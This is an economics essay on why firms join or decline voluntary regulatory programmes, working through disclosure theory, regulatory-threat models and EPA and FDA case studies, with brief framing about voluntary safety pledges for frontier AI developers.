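# Why firms decline optional regulatory pathways, and what that predicts for voluntary AI safety programmes

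## What an optional pathway is and how a firm decides whether to take it

An optional regulatory pathway is a route, programme, code or pledge that a government offers to firms and that a firm may legally decline. A regulator might promise a quicker review to companies that share more data, or offer public credit to factories that cut pollution below the legal limit. Economists have studied such arrangements mostly in environmental policy, under the names "voluntary programme" and "voluntary agreement". Delmas and Keller (2005) describe the environmental kind as a collaboration between firms and regulators, or other third parties, in which the firms commit to improving the natural environment and get some private benefit for supplying a public good.

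Governments began using optional pathways in the late 1980s. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek counted 42 federal initiatives in the United States after 1988, some from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and some from trade associations, with more than 7,000 participants by 1998. Ten years later the EPA's website listed 62 programmes, according to Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. Since 2023 governments have taken the same approach with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, asking them to sign safety pledges, follow a code of practice and let officials test models before release.

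Uptake of these offers, old and new, ranges from hardly any firms to nearly every firm that could join. An explanation of why firms decline is therefore of little use unless it also explains why nearly all of them sometimes join.

### Four kinds of pathway

The kinds differ most usefully in what happens to a firm that says no.

One kind of optional pathway is an alternative route to a permission the firm needs anyway. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must get a licence, whichever procedure it chooses. If it declines the new procedure, it goes through the ordinary one, whose delays and costs it already knows, so the new procedure benefits the company only as far as it improves on the ordinary one.

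Another kind of optional pathway is a programme whose terms go beyond what the law requires. A firm that declines carries on as before, so the government has to give firms a reason to join. That reason may be only favourable publicity, or it may be looser rules elsewhere. Innes and Sam (2008) mention less frequent reporting and faster permit reviews among the rewards in one EPA scheme.

A code that eases proof of legal compliance works differently, because the law binds the firm whether or not it follows the code. A firm that declines must show by its own means that it complies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example. When following a code also gives a firm legal protection, lawyers call that protection a safe harbour.

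The last kind of pathway is the signed pledge, a public promise that usually has no legal force. Rivals often sign on the same day. Signing takes little effort, and most of the burden comes later, if the firm keeps its word. A refusal can be conspicuous, since anyone can see who is missing from the list of signatories.

Economists usually classify voluntary schemes by who writes the terms. Fleckinger and Glachant distinguish negotiated agreements, which are common in Europe and Japan, from American-style public programmes, in which the regulator sets the goals and invites firms to meet them, and from self-regulation, which a firm undertakes alone. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, use much the same three categories. This division is useful for studying bargaining but less helpful for predicting who joins, because a firm that refuses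 a negotiated agreement can end up in the same position as one that refuses a public programme. Self-regulation with no government offer behind it is not an optional pathway, although it can change what governments later offer.

### Uptake and fulfilment

Uptake is the share of eligible firms that join. Fulfilment is the extent to which a firm that joins does what it promised. Suppose a hundred firms are eligible for a scheme. If ten join and do everything they promised, the result is about the same as if all hundred join and each does a tenth of what it promised, yet the government would announce uptake of 10 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

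Delmas and Keller examined this gap in WasteWise, an EPA programme to reduce municipal solid waste. They focused on free riding, where a firm benefits from what others do without contributing itself. Free riders can erode a programme's credibility, and the programme may not survive that loss, because its reputation is a large part of what members get from joining.

Even full compliance with a programme's terms may not show that the programme changed what firms do. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides from a Delhi college that follows Charles Kolstad's textbook on environmental economics, notes that the best performers are the most likely to join. These firms can meet every term without changing anything, while the worst polluters stay outside. A programme may also suffer from another kind of adverse selection, in which it appeals more to firms that want its label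 than to firms that meet its aims. High uptake alone therefore doesn't show that a programme has succeeded.

### The decision as a sum

Whether to join is a narrower question than whether to perform, and a simple inequality captures most of it. A firm joins when

p·B + T > A + D + L + W

B is the benefit that the government promises, and p is the chance that it arrives. The two are separate because the official who makes the promise often cannot keep it alone, since another agency, a court or the next administration may have a say. T is the expected cost of the government action that the firm avoids by joining. The other four terms count against joining. A is the transaction cost, meaning the staff time, fees, negotiation and delay needed to join and stay in. D is the disclosure risk, the expected harm if information given to the regulator reaches enforcers, litigants, rivals or the public.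 L is lock-in, the loss from being held to a design, method or promise after circumstances change. W is the value of waiting, or what the firm gains by letting others go first and deciding once more is known.

Probably no real firm fills in these numbers. The inequality also assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, and it adds up terms that overlap in practice (a firm that fears disclosure will spend more on lawyers, which also raises A). It is useful for identifying which term drove the decision in a given case.

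In a hypothetical example, a regulator offers a firm a faster review worth $2 million, and the firm puts the probability p that the regulator will keep this promise at 0.5. The firm also values avoided government action at $0.1 million, so the expected benefit of joining is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 = $1.1 million. Against this, it puts transaction cost at $0.45 million, disclosure risk at $0.3 million, lock-in at $0.2 million and the value of waiting at $0.2 million, a total of $1.15 million. The firm declines because the benefit falls short by $50,000. If the regulator then builds a record of keeping its promises and the firm raises p to 0.8, with the other figures unchanged, the expected benefit rises to $1.7 million and the firm joins. The break-even value of p is 0.525, so in this example a very small increase in trust is enough to reverse the decision.

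Doubt about the promise raises W as well as lowering p. To see the effect on W alone, suppose that the regulator had offered the firm a certain benefit of 1.0 instead of an even chance of 2.0. The expected benefit is the same, but the firm has nothing to learn by watching others, so W drops to zero. The firm then compares 1.1 with 0.95 and joins, whereas it would stay out if offered the even chance of 2.0. Waiting is valuable in the doubtful case because a firm that joins and never receives the benefit has spent 0.95 and recovered only 0.1, a loss of $850,000. It may avoid that loss by waiting until another firm has tried.

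W also depends on the terms of the offer. If the offer closes in a month, a firm gains little by waiting. If early members can shape the rules, W may be negative.

### Why refusing might look like an admission

Nearly every pathway involves disclosing something, so disclosure risk seems the obvious reason for firms to stay out. But according to a famous argument in economics, nearly all firms will disclose voluntarily, because everyone will assume the worst about a firm that keeps quiet and it will suffer as a result.

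*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose what they know. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and a hundred apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, so might as well disclose the exact number. This result holds even for a monopolist.

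With several firms, the argument proceeds in rounds. In an example with four firms, customers would value the firms' safety records at 100, 80, 30 and 10 if they could see them. Each firm knows its own record. Customers know the four values but not which firm has which.

1. If all four keep quiet, customers treat each as average, at 55. The firms worth 100 and 80 are both losing by this, so they publish.
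2. Customers now know that a silent firm is worth either 30 or 10, and value it at 20. The firm worth 30 publishes.
3. Only one firm is still silent, and customers know that it must be the one worth 10. It can publish or not, as it likes.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. If the regulator can detect any withholding and communication costs nothing, the regulator responds at equilibrium with "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

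Joining a demanding programme is a kind of disclosure, because a firm with a bad record would find it harder to get through. But the argument does not apply to every optional pathway. If it did, every eligible firm except the worst would join, and governments would hardly need to require disclosure. The main conditions, which Grossman states himself, are that the claim must be easy to communicate and easy to check afterwards. A diamond's weight meets both, but a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not, since no one can settle what "best" means. Safety claims fall between the two, because outsiders can count incidents, but "our product is safe" is closer to the doctor's boast.

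In a model that the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, the argument fails because publishing is costly. If publishing costs each of the four firms 25, whether in auditors' fees or in secrets that rivals pick up, the firm worth 100 still publishes and keeps 75. The firm worth 80 also publishes, since keeping 55 is better than being taken for a poor performer. But the firm worth 30 would keep only 5 by publishing, so it stays silent like the firm worth 10, and customers value both at 20. The unravelling stops halfway. If the cost rises to 65, no firm publishes, and customers go on treating all four as average. They don't take silence as a bad sign, because the best firm is silent too.

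Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that would cost the business nothing to release. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information. Suppose that publishing is free again, but that only half of all firms have ever measured their safety record, and that customers cannot tell which half. A silent firm may have had a bad result or may never have measured, so customers must average over both possibilities. With the values above, they value a silent firm at about 43. Firms that have measured their record and found it to be worth 10 or 30 therefore gain by staying silent. Milgrom had recognised that his own model depends on the buyer being able, in effect, to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He also showed that when the buyer has time to take in only a few facts,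 the seller reports the most favourable ones, which is a discouraging result for a regulator with a small staff.

Both failures affect how a refusal looks to outsiders. When a pathway is expensive to enter and few firms have joined, a refusal has many innocent explanations, and no one thinks less of the firm. Most of those explanations no longer apply once joining is cheap and nearly every firm has done it, so a firm that stays out invites suspicion. Avoiding that suspicion counts as part of B in the inequality. Both low and high uptake therefore tend to sustain themselves, which may partly explain why schemes that look alike on paper end up with either very low or very high uptake.

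### Volunteering to head off a rule

That leaves T. The standard treatment is the model that Segerson and Miceli (1998) set out in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, where a firm volunteers because it fears something worse. The SRCC slides lay out a version of the game in three moves. A regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement to cut its emissions by some amount. The firm accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the legislature passes a binding rule with a certain probability, here written q, and otherwise does nothing. Each tonne costs the firm less to cut under the agreement than under the rule, because the agreement leaves it free to choose its method. The firm accepts whenever

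cost under the agreement ≤ q × cost under the rule

An example with invented figures shows how much a firm's decision depends on q, the chance of a rule. Suppose the first tonne of pollution cut is worth $100 to society, and each further tonne is worth a dollar less than the one before. Cutting a tonne costs the firm $40 under a rule and $20 under an agreement. A legislature that weighs benefit against cost would require 60 tonnes, which would cost the firm $2,400. If the chance of a rule is one half, the firm's expected cost of refusing an agreement is $1,200. Cutting 60 tonnes under an agreement would cost the same, so the firm will accept any offer up to 60 tonnes. If the chance is one quarter, it will accept at most 30 tonnes, and if it is one in ten, at most 12.

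The regulator also has a lower limit, because it will not accept an agreement that is worse for society than the expected result of leaving the matter to the legislature. If the chance of a rule is even, that limit is about 12 tonnes, and bargaining decides where between 12 and 60 the two sides end up. The best agreement for society would be 80 tonnes, where one more tonne is worth the $20 it costs. The firm will consider 80 only if the chance of a rule is at least two thirds.

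Segerson and Miceli's companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows more generally that when there is only one firm, an agreement that leaves both sides better off always exists. The agreed abatement generally rises as legislation becomes more likely, and if legislation is likely enough, it can reach the socially best amount, though it may not. The threat of legislation determines how much a firm will offer as well as whether it offers anything. Universal uptake is therefore little evidence of a programme's strength, because a weak threat can lead every firm to join an agreement that requires little of them.

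Segerson and Miceli took the probability of legislation as given. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise that probability through effort, such as gathering evidence and arguing the case before legislators, and the firm moves first. If the firm cleans up a little on its own initiative, society would gain less from a law, so the regulator has less reason to push for one. Legislation becomes less likely, and the firm can then get a less demanding agreement. In the model, this early cleanup leaves society worse off if an agreement follows, but better off if legislation is the regulator's only tool.

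Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash conclude in *Motivating without Mandates* that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on community pressure and background regulatory threats, and that even where researchers can detect an effect on firms' behaviour, it is generally small. A later review, Segerson's *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018), examines both the advantages and the drawbacks of relying on threats. The main difficulty in theory is that a threat normally applies to a whole industry, so a firm can escape it by letting other firms volunteer.

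Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, consider an industry of two identical firms, each earning $100 and emitting 10 units. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and if the firms miss that target, it will impose a tax that leaves each with $64. If both volunteer, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one volunteers, it must cut all 4 units and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. Each firm therefore prefers to stay out if the other volunteers, because $100 is more than $96, but to volunteer if the other stays out, because $84 is more than $64. In the stable outcome, exactly one firm volunteers and meets the target alone, while the other earns more by free riding. The model does not determine which firm volunteers.

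If the regulator in the example sets a more ambitious target of 12 units of emissions, a lone volunteer ends up with $36, the same as it would have had under the tax. It then also becomes a stable outcome for both firms to refuse, even though both would earn $84 if they joined together.

Free riding resembles waiting, but a firm that waits hopes to learn from the firms that join, while a free rider hopes their joining will be enough to prevent a rule. Because of free riding, a firm should count T only to the extent that its own refusal changes the odds of a rule. In an industry of thousands of firms, no single refusal does, so T is close to zero for each firm even if the industry as a whole is worried. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and any one of them that stayed out alone could expect its government to notice.

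## Two voluntary programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA started Project XL in 1995 and the National Environmental Performance Track in 2000. Both carried hardly any threat of a binding rule, so a factory's decision depended almost entirely on whether the reward was worth the trouble of joining. Project XL offered a large reward that was hard to get, while Performance Track offered a small one that was easier to get.

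### How Project XL worked

President Clinton and Vice President Gore announced Project XL (short for "excellence and leadership") in March 1995, as one of 25 reforms of environmental regulation. A company could propose its own substitute for some of the rules that applied to its factory, as long as the result was "superior environmental performance". The EPA used this phrase to mean better performance than the factory would achieve by complying with current rules and any future rules the company could reasonably expect.

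Companies often asked for a single cap on a plant's emissions instead of separate limits for each source. They hoped for lower compliance costs, quick review, and freedom from having their pollution controls reassessed whenever they responded to a competitor (Steinzor 1996, *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL*). A company that often changed its products could value that freedom more than any saving on equipment.

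To get an agreement, a company first submitted a proposal. If the EPA selected it, the company negotiated the terms with the EPA's regional office and headquarters, the state's environmental agency, and "stakeholders", mainly local residents and environmental groups. The company, the EPA and the state each had a veto. The EPA left the company to organise the talks with stakeholders, and when it reviewed four of the first projects, it found that the companies had done this in several ways.

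The target was 50 projects. Lund, who managed the programme, writes in the history *Project XL* that the EPA planned for each negotiation to take six months and expected proposals to compete for places. By February 2000 Lund counted about 50 projects, but that included those still under negotiation. According to the EPA, negotiations under the original procedure had taken 24 months or more. After streamlining the procedure in 1998, the agency expected most agreements to take between six months and a year. A redevelopment project in Atlanta got the first phase of its agreement signed in eight months.

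Only fifty factories took part in Project XL, but the EPA had asked for that number, so the programme is weak evidence of low uptake. It is a useful case because researchers measured what joining cost.

### What an agreement cost

*The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (Blackman and Mazurek, 2001) estimates these costs from a telephone survey conducted in autumn 1998. The sample was 11 projects, according to the 1999 working paper. Interviewers spoke to people at the factories and the EPA's regional offices who had negotiated the agreements. The average project cost the factory $350,000 and the regional office $110,000, a total of $460,000, before the factory had changed any of its operations. These figures come from the research team's final report to the EPA, *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL* (Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues).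 They exclude spending by the EPA's headquarters, which hardly anyone had tracked.

About half of the cost came from dealing with the EPA itself, first in the regions and then in getting final approval from headquarters. Talks with local groups, which many critics had expected to be the expensive part, accounted for only about a fifth. When respondents ranked a list of problems, the two that factories and EPA staff most often put at the top were unclear guidance on what "superior" performance meant and poor coordination between EPA offices.

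Both problems came from the programme's design. To encourage creativity, the EPA had chosen not to define a baseline for judging improvement. Steinzor describes the result as "a regulatory free-for-all". The paper company Weyerhaeuser, for example, attached a ten-page list of the exemptions it wanted to a draft agreement for a mill in Georgia. The list included a ban on future state and local fees for its water discharges. EPA staff joked, "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL." Steinzor also points out that the EPA had given the programme to its policy office, whose staff were keen on experiments but had no regulatory authority. They could invite a company to take part, but then had to persuade colleagues who ran the air, water and waste programmes to approve the deal.

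Those colleagues had little to gain. Susskind and Secunda argue in *The Risks and the Advantages of Agency Discretion* that Congress set the EPA's budget largely by counting its enforcement actions and the penalties it collected. Secunda, an EPA enforcement lawyer, had been a regional legal coordinator for Project XL. An official who spent a year helping a factory depart from the rules added nothing to those totals, and would presumably be blamed if the factory then polluted more.

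### Whether the cost kept out ambitious proposals

The research team compared 23 characteristics of the factories and their proposals to see why some agreements cost more than others. Cost varied with the complexity of the proposal, but not with the characteristics of the firm or the negotiation. The team split the sample at the median cost of $540,000. Every factory in the expensive half had asked either to cover more than one site or to be exempt from getting a new air permit each time it changed its production process. No factory in the cheaper half had asked for the permit exemption, and only one had asked to cover more than one site.

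Project XL was meant to attract these more ambitious requests, since an agreement that tested a new way of issuing permits could teach the EPA more than one that trimmed some paperwork. The survey can't show whether high costs drove such proposals away, because it included only people who had gone through the negotiations and so missed any company that the likely cost had deterred. Some ambitious proposals did go forward, and a complex proposal may also promise larger savings, which would justify a higher cost. With 11 projects, the evidence shows only that ambitious proposals were expensive and that an unknown number of firms may have decided against them. Nearly all the firms in the sample were large, which fits this conclusion, because a fixed cost of $350,000 is easier for a big business to recover.

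In the team's theoretical model, high entry costs also limit how much a regulator can demand. Suppose looser rules would save a company $1 million. If negotiating costs the company $350,000, the EPA can demand up to $650,000 of extra pollution control before the company declines. If negotiating costs $800,000, that limit falls to $200,000.

The model also suggests that the EPA's plan to extend successful experiments to everyone else weakened the incentive to go first. A company that waited could hope to get the same flexibility without paying for the negotiation. Krupnick and colleagues compare this to inventing a product without a patent. They conclude that if copying is free, there may be no terms attractive enough to bring in the first company.

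### The negotiation over 3M's plant at Hutchinson

Project XL's best-documented failure was at a plant in Hutchinson, Minnesota, where 3M made videotape. 3M should have been an easy partner, because it had already worked with the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency on a flexible air permit for another plant, issued in 1993, and both wanted to go further. The state proposed the Hutchinson plant in June 1995, and the EPA accepted the proposal that November.

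The main pollutants at issue were volatile organic compounds, solvents that evaporate into the air and contribute to smog. Marcus, Geffen and Sexton, in *Advising, Monitoring, and Evaluating a Minnesota Pollution Control Agency Pilot Project*, report that the plant had cut these emissions by 87 per cent since 1987 while its production grew by nearly 70 per cent. 3M wanted a ten-year cap of 4,500 tons a year, under which it could expand and change its processes freely. Whether that cap was "superior" depended on what it was compared with.

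| Baseline | Tons a year | The proposed cap of 4,500 tons is |
|---|---|---|
| What the plant's legal limits allowed in 1996 | 33,989 | 87% lower |
| What the draft agreement assumed that normal permitting would allow | 3,278 | 37% higher |
| What the plant emitted in 1995 | 2,307 | 95% higher |

The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency preferred the first comparison. Its *1998 Project XL Report to the Minnesota Legislature* argued that a company with a good record should have flexibility under a cap far below the legal limit. One ten-page permit would have replaced about 20 permits totalling some 300 pages, and 3M would have published its daily emissions on the internet.

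The second figure comes from comments by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC 1996), an environmental group. The group objected that the cap offered reductions "only on paper" and would let the plant emit more of these compounds than all but the 70 most polluting facilities in the country. The objection has some force, because 3M expected production to grow by nearly 70 per cent again. If emissions grew in step with production, they would reach about 3,900 tons, still well under the cap.

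The EPA's position was closer to the environmentalists', but it raised its objections late. The state agency recalls that on 10 June 1996 it asked EPA officials whether they had any significant issues with the draft permit, and that they said none remained. On 2 July the EPA sent comments raising several. It wanted a permit of five years instead of ten, stronger enforcement terms, and a yearly calculation showing that the plant emitted less of each pollutant than it would have under the ordinary rules. It suggested a margin of at least 10 per cent. The state thought these guarantees would cancel out the paperwork savings that made the deal attractive.

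Thirty people met all day on 30 July to try to save the agreement. The state coordinator's minutes, Ronchak (1996), *Meeting Summary*, record progress on several smaller points but none on what "superior" meant or how to treat the pollution controls that 3M had already installed voluntarily. The group never reached the item headed "Legal Mechanism". A week later 3M accepted compromise wording, which the state sent to Washington in Ronchak (1996), *Letter from Andrew Ronchak to Fred Hanson*. By Lund's account, the EPA and 3M eventually worked out a test of performance, but it was too complicated to explain to the public, and 3M balked at making it enforceable. With a permit deadline approaching, no one had the energy left to simplify the test. 3M withdrew in December 1996.

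Government Executive's *Clearing the Air* (1997) reports 3M's explanation that it could not promise improvement unless the EPA counted its earlier reductions. Ronchak told the magazine that Project XL would "help the dirty facilities and penalize the good ones". A plant that has never tried to cut its emissions can promise a large reduction cheaply, whereas a plant that has already cut them by 87 per cent has only the harder cuts left. A baseline of actual emissions therefore attracts firms that have done little to cut them. Yet a baseline of legal limits rewards a firm for what it has already done and may let pollution rise. Lund replies that environmental leaders came to Project XL for new kinds of regulation and had little interest in showing off more smokestack filters, and that the EPA would credit past efforts case by case. That compromise was reasonable, but case-by-case judgment also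 made the negotiations so expensive.

### Whether the EPA could keep its side

Congress never passed a law authorising Project XL. The EPA could change its own regulations but could not waive a statute. Lund admits that talk of throwing away the rule book gave many companies the wrong impression.

At first the EPA considered relying on enforcement discretion, which meant leaving the rules in place and promising not to enforce them against participants. But several environmental statutes allow private citizens to sue polluters, and the EPA's promise would not have stopped them. Zosel (1995), in *Letter from Tom Zosel to Herman*, complained on 3M's behalf that describing participating plants as "violating" the rules would leave them "vulnerable to citizen suit enforcement". A factory might rebuild a production line in reliance on the agreement, and a neighbour could still sue it under the original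 rule. The promise would therefore have given the least protection to plants that someone wanted to sue, which were probably the ones that needed it most.

By April 1997 the EPA had found a better method. It wrote each project's terms into a permit, a waiver or a site-specific regulation, so that a participant who obeyed the terms was obeying the law. Opponents could still challenge the EPA's decision, but the company had protection. This raised p, the decision formula's term for the chance that the promised benefit would arrive. It also raised the transaction cost, because each agreement now needed its own legal instrument, and often a matching one from the state. Krupnick and colleagues name uncertainty about the programme's legal basis as one of the main causes of high costs. Marcus and colleagues, who had taken part in the Hutchinson talks, recommended a statute. Members of Congress introduced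 bills in 1997 and 1999, but the EPA had mixed feelings because it thought its inability to alter statutes reassured a public that might otherwise have seen Project XL as deregulation.

Firms that did reach an agreement seem to have benefited. Lund reports that the sponsors of the seven longest-running projects were meeting or exceeding their commitments and getting larger benefits than they had forecast. Lund was in charge of the programme, and these seven projects had survived a process that wore other firms out, but the benefits still appear to have been real for firms with the resources to pursue them.

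### Performance Track

The EPA dropped individual negotiation in the National Environmental Performance Track. Facilities applied under standard criteria and promised several improvements beyond what the law required. In return, they got public recognition and modest regulatory relief. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash treat such programmes as government-run clubs, with conditions for entry and benefits for members.

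Entry to Performance Track was much quicker than entry to Project XL. The programme began in June 2000, and the EPA admitted 228 charter members on 13 December. Membership later passed 500. The EPA called Performance Track its "flagship" voluntary programme, and officials repeatedly said that it had attracted the country's top environmental performers and led them to make significant gains.

Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, tested that description and found no way to show that the members were top performers. Members stood out most for their greater tendency to engage with government and community groups. This makes sense, because a factory whose staff already talk to regulators and hold open days can apply with little extra work and benefits more from a public award. A factory with equally low emissions but no interest in publicity would gain little by applying.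 The criteria were meant to select for environmental performance, but the reward appealed to outgoing firms, which were not necessarily the best performers.

Members' fulfilment of their commitments looked worse than uptake. The blog post *government sponsored greenwashing* (2008), which reproduces part of a Philadelphia Inquirer investigation, quotes an internal EPA analysis that found "considerable non-compliance" among members. Enforcement records at the time showed six member companies with serious violations and 43 with other formal actions pending. The EPA's inspector general had also sampled 30 members and found that only two had met all four goals they had set for themselves.

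That last figure is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. If every facility had an even chance of meeting each goal, independently of the others, one in sixteen would meet all four, or about two in a sample of 30. The result is therefore compatible with members meeting half of their goals, some of which they might never have attempted outside the programme. The auditors' more general finding, that the EPA could not show how the programme would lead to the results it wanted, is harder to excuse.

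The EPA presented Performance Track on its page *Performance Track Origins and Endorsements* as a complement to existing programmes, a way to protect the environment while finding chances to cut costs and encourage new technology. Supporters never claimed that it could replace ordinary regulation. Carol Browner, who headed the EPA when the programme began, said that participating businesses were "going beyond compliance". Some surely were, since the auditors found that some members, though not all, performed better than average. But the label was most of what members received, and good and ordinary performers got the same one, so the public could learn little about either from it.

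The EPA closed the programme in 2009, early in the Obama administration. By then the audit and the newspaper investigation had both undermined the claim that membership identified the best firms. Coglianese and Nash later concluded in The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* that the programme "never achieved any demonstrable success". In their longer study, they blamed the model's inherent limits more than poor management, arguing that a programme of this type could not induce dramatic gains.

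### Easy entry and valuable rewards

A regulator would find it hard to combine Project XL's rewards with Performance Track's ease of entry, because the reward was part of what made Project XL hard to enter. An agency can hand out a plaque after a brief check, because little harm follows if the recipient doesn't deserve it. If it exempts a factory from air permits for ten years, a mistake could mean thousands of tons of pollution, so someone has to examine the plant's processes, predict its growth and decide what happens if the prediction is wrong. At Hutchinson, the environmentalists were asking for that examination.

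Much of the expense of Project XL was nevertheless avoidable. Participants complained chiefly about vague standards and disagreements between EPA offices, neither of which protected anyone from pollution. The Atlanta agreement, reached in eight months, suggests that better procedures could save a good deal of time, though it is only one project and covered only a first phase. If the EPA had defined the baseline before inviting proposals, 3M would still have declined, but it might have learned that there was no deal in a month instead of more than a year, and spent less money.

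Performance Track avoided those costs and gained members, but membership may have done little to change how firms behaved. Because joining was easy, a small reward was enough to attract firms, but it gave the EPA little to bargain with when it wanted more from them. The two programmes differed in too many ways to serve as a controlled comparison, and firms in both risked little by telling the regulator about their operations. Even a quick application may not seem worthwhile to a manufacturer if the regulator could find a dangerous defect and order it to stop selling its product.

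## Medical device makers and the fear of what an inspection reveals

In 2002 Congress gave makers of medical devices an alternative to inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drugs and devices. The Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act let them hire an outside organisation, accredited by the FDA, to inspect their factories instead. By January 2008 accredited organisations had carried out five such inspections.

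### How an accredited inspection worked

The law already required the FDA to inspect American factories every two years if they made medium-risk or high-risk devices, such as hearing aids and pacemakers, but the agency had too few staff to do it. Manufacturers that exported also had to satisfy foreign governments, which wanted their own inspections. Congress hoped that outside inspectors could increase the number of factories inspected and satisfy several governments with one visit.

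The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set out the procedure in *Medical Devices* (2007).

1. The manufacturer asked the FDA for permission to use a particular accredited organisation. It had to sell, or plan to sell, its devices abroad as well as in the United States, and the factory's last inspection must not have found violations serious enough for an official warning.
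2. If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer signed a contract with the organisation, arranged a date and paid for the visit.
3. The organisation inspected the factory and sent its report to the FDA.
4. The FDA decided whether the factory complied with the law. It could still send its own inspectors afterwards.

A private inspector's report went to the same officials as an FDA inspector's would have, and they had the same powers to act on it, so hiring a private inspector gave the manufacturer no privacy from the regulator.

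Inspection bodies were keener on the programme than manufacturers were. The FDA accepted 17 of the 23 organisations that applied for accreditation, but one soon withdrew. Inspectors then had to take classes and complete three joint inspections with FDA staff, at factories whose owners had volunteered to host them. By the end of October 2006, only seven of the 16 remaining organisations had anyone qualified to inspect alone.

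Between March 2004, when the FDA cleared the first organisation, and October 2006, accredited organisations inspected two factories on their own, one in the United States and one abroad. In that time the FDA made 277 inspections that manufacturers might have been able to give to an accredited organisation. The true number is lower, since the FDA did not know which of those factories exported. Even if only a third qualified, accredited organisations did about one in fifty of the eligible inspections.

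Crosse (2008), GAO's director for health care, told a House subcommittee in *Medical Devices* that the total had reached five by January 2008. Congress had relaxed the eligibility rules a few months earlier, and one large manufacturer was arranging inspections of 20 of its factories, so demand may have been about to grow. A second scheme, which the FDA ran jointly with Canada, had produced two inspections in 16 months.

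### Why so few manufacturers asked for one

GAO put this question to FDA officials, six manufacturers, three trade associations and four accredited organisations. It warned that the sample was too small to represent the whole industry. Interviewees saw two main attractions. A manufacturer might face fewer inspections in total, and it could choose the date months ahead, whereas the FDA usually gave about a week's notice. The American factory that used the programme did get a single inspection covering US, Canadian and EU rules.

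Cost was one deterrent. The FDA charged nothing for its own inspections, while the accredited organisations expected to charge between $1,700 and $2,500 a day. They expected the FDA's rules to add two or more days to an inspection that the manufacturer already needed for other countries. Two extra days would cost between $3,400 and $5,000, before travel, preparation and report writing. Factories in Project XL had paid far more just to negotiate. The expense might deter a small firm, but it would have been negligible for Abbott and Siemens, both of which GAO interviewed.

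Some manufacturers doubted they would get the promised saving. One had heard from its usual inspection body that it would carry out two separate inspections rather than combine them. Others had a reason to wait until the body they already used had finished its training, or until it was clear how the FDA would treat the reports. These firms were not necessarily afraid of an inspection, and might have joined later, once someone else had tried the programme.

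The remaining deterrent was what the inspection might find. According to Crosse, FDA officials estimated that they inspected American makers of high-risk devices every three years and makers of medium-risk devices every five. For foreign factories, the intervals were six and 27 years. A manufacturer that hired an accredited organisation was therefore volunteering for an inspection now that might otherwise be years away. One industry representative asked GAO why a manufacturer would request and pay for an inspection that could end with the FDA closing it down. Most of the outside representatives and the FDA agreed that this was a possible deterrent.

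An invented example shows how this fear differs from reluctance to pay. Suppose an inspection carries a $5,000 fee and a one-in-fifty chance of an order that costs the manufacturer $1 million. The expected loss from the order is $20,000, four times the fee. If the FDA is coming next month anyway, the manufacturer faces that risk either way, so only the fee and the convenience affect its choice. If the FDA isn't due for five years, most of the $20,000 counts against volunteering, because the manufacturer could otherwise use that time to find and fix the fault itself. The risk added by volunteering therefore depends on how soon the FDA would have inspected anyway. By making FDA inspections infrequent, the shortage of inspectors that led Congress to create the programme also made it unattractive to join.

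The training inspections offer a rough way to separate the two motives. FDA staff had instructions to ask manufacturers, where appropriate, to host a joint inspection when notifying them of an upcoming visit. By January 2008, 44 joint inspections had taken place, compared with five independent ones. A manufacturer already due for an FDA inspection revealed little more by letting an outside inspector join, so the outsider's presence was probably not the main obstacle. But too few manufacturers agreed to host for all the organisations to finish their training. Some people told GAO that manufacturers might expect a trainee and an FDA official to be especially thorough in front of each other. Independent inspections also required a fee and a qualified inspector, so fear of exposure can't explain the whole gap between 44 and five.

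For large manufacturers, fear of what an inspection would reveal probably mattered more than the fee. The programme was open only to factories without a recent official warning, so even firms with respectable records seem to have been wary of asking for an inspection.

### Lawyers and laboratories as the source of the risk

The FDA's Voluntary Improvement Program grew out of a pilot that the agency launched in 2018 with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, which runs the programme. Outside appraisers, rather than regulatory inspectors, score a factory's working practices and suggest improvements, and they do not look for violations. If manufacturers had worried only about regulators, this design should have removed most of that worry.

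Manufacturers' comments on the FDA's May 2022 draft guidance for the programme raised a different worry, that taking part could expose them in lawsuits. The BRIDGE Coalition, a group of device makers, asked for a statement that participation was no admission of liability and for limits on "discovery", the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side can demand documents from the other. An appraiser trying to help might write that a factory's testing procedure was weak, and a patient injured by one of its devices could later use that sentence in court. *Stakeholders see disclosure risk in FDA’s voluntary improvement program* (McCarty, 2022) reports that the coalition wanted protection similar to that for manufacturers' reports of device problems, and that device makers considered this protection critical to taking part.

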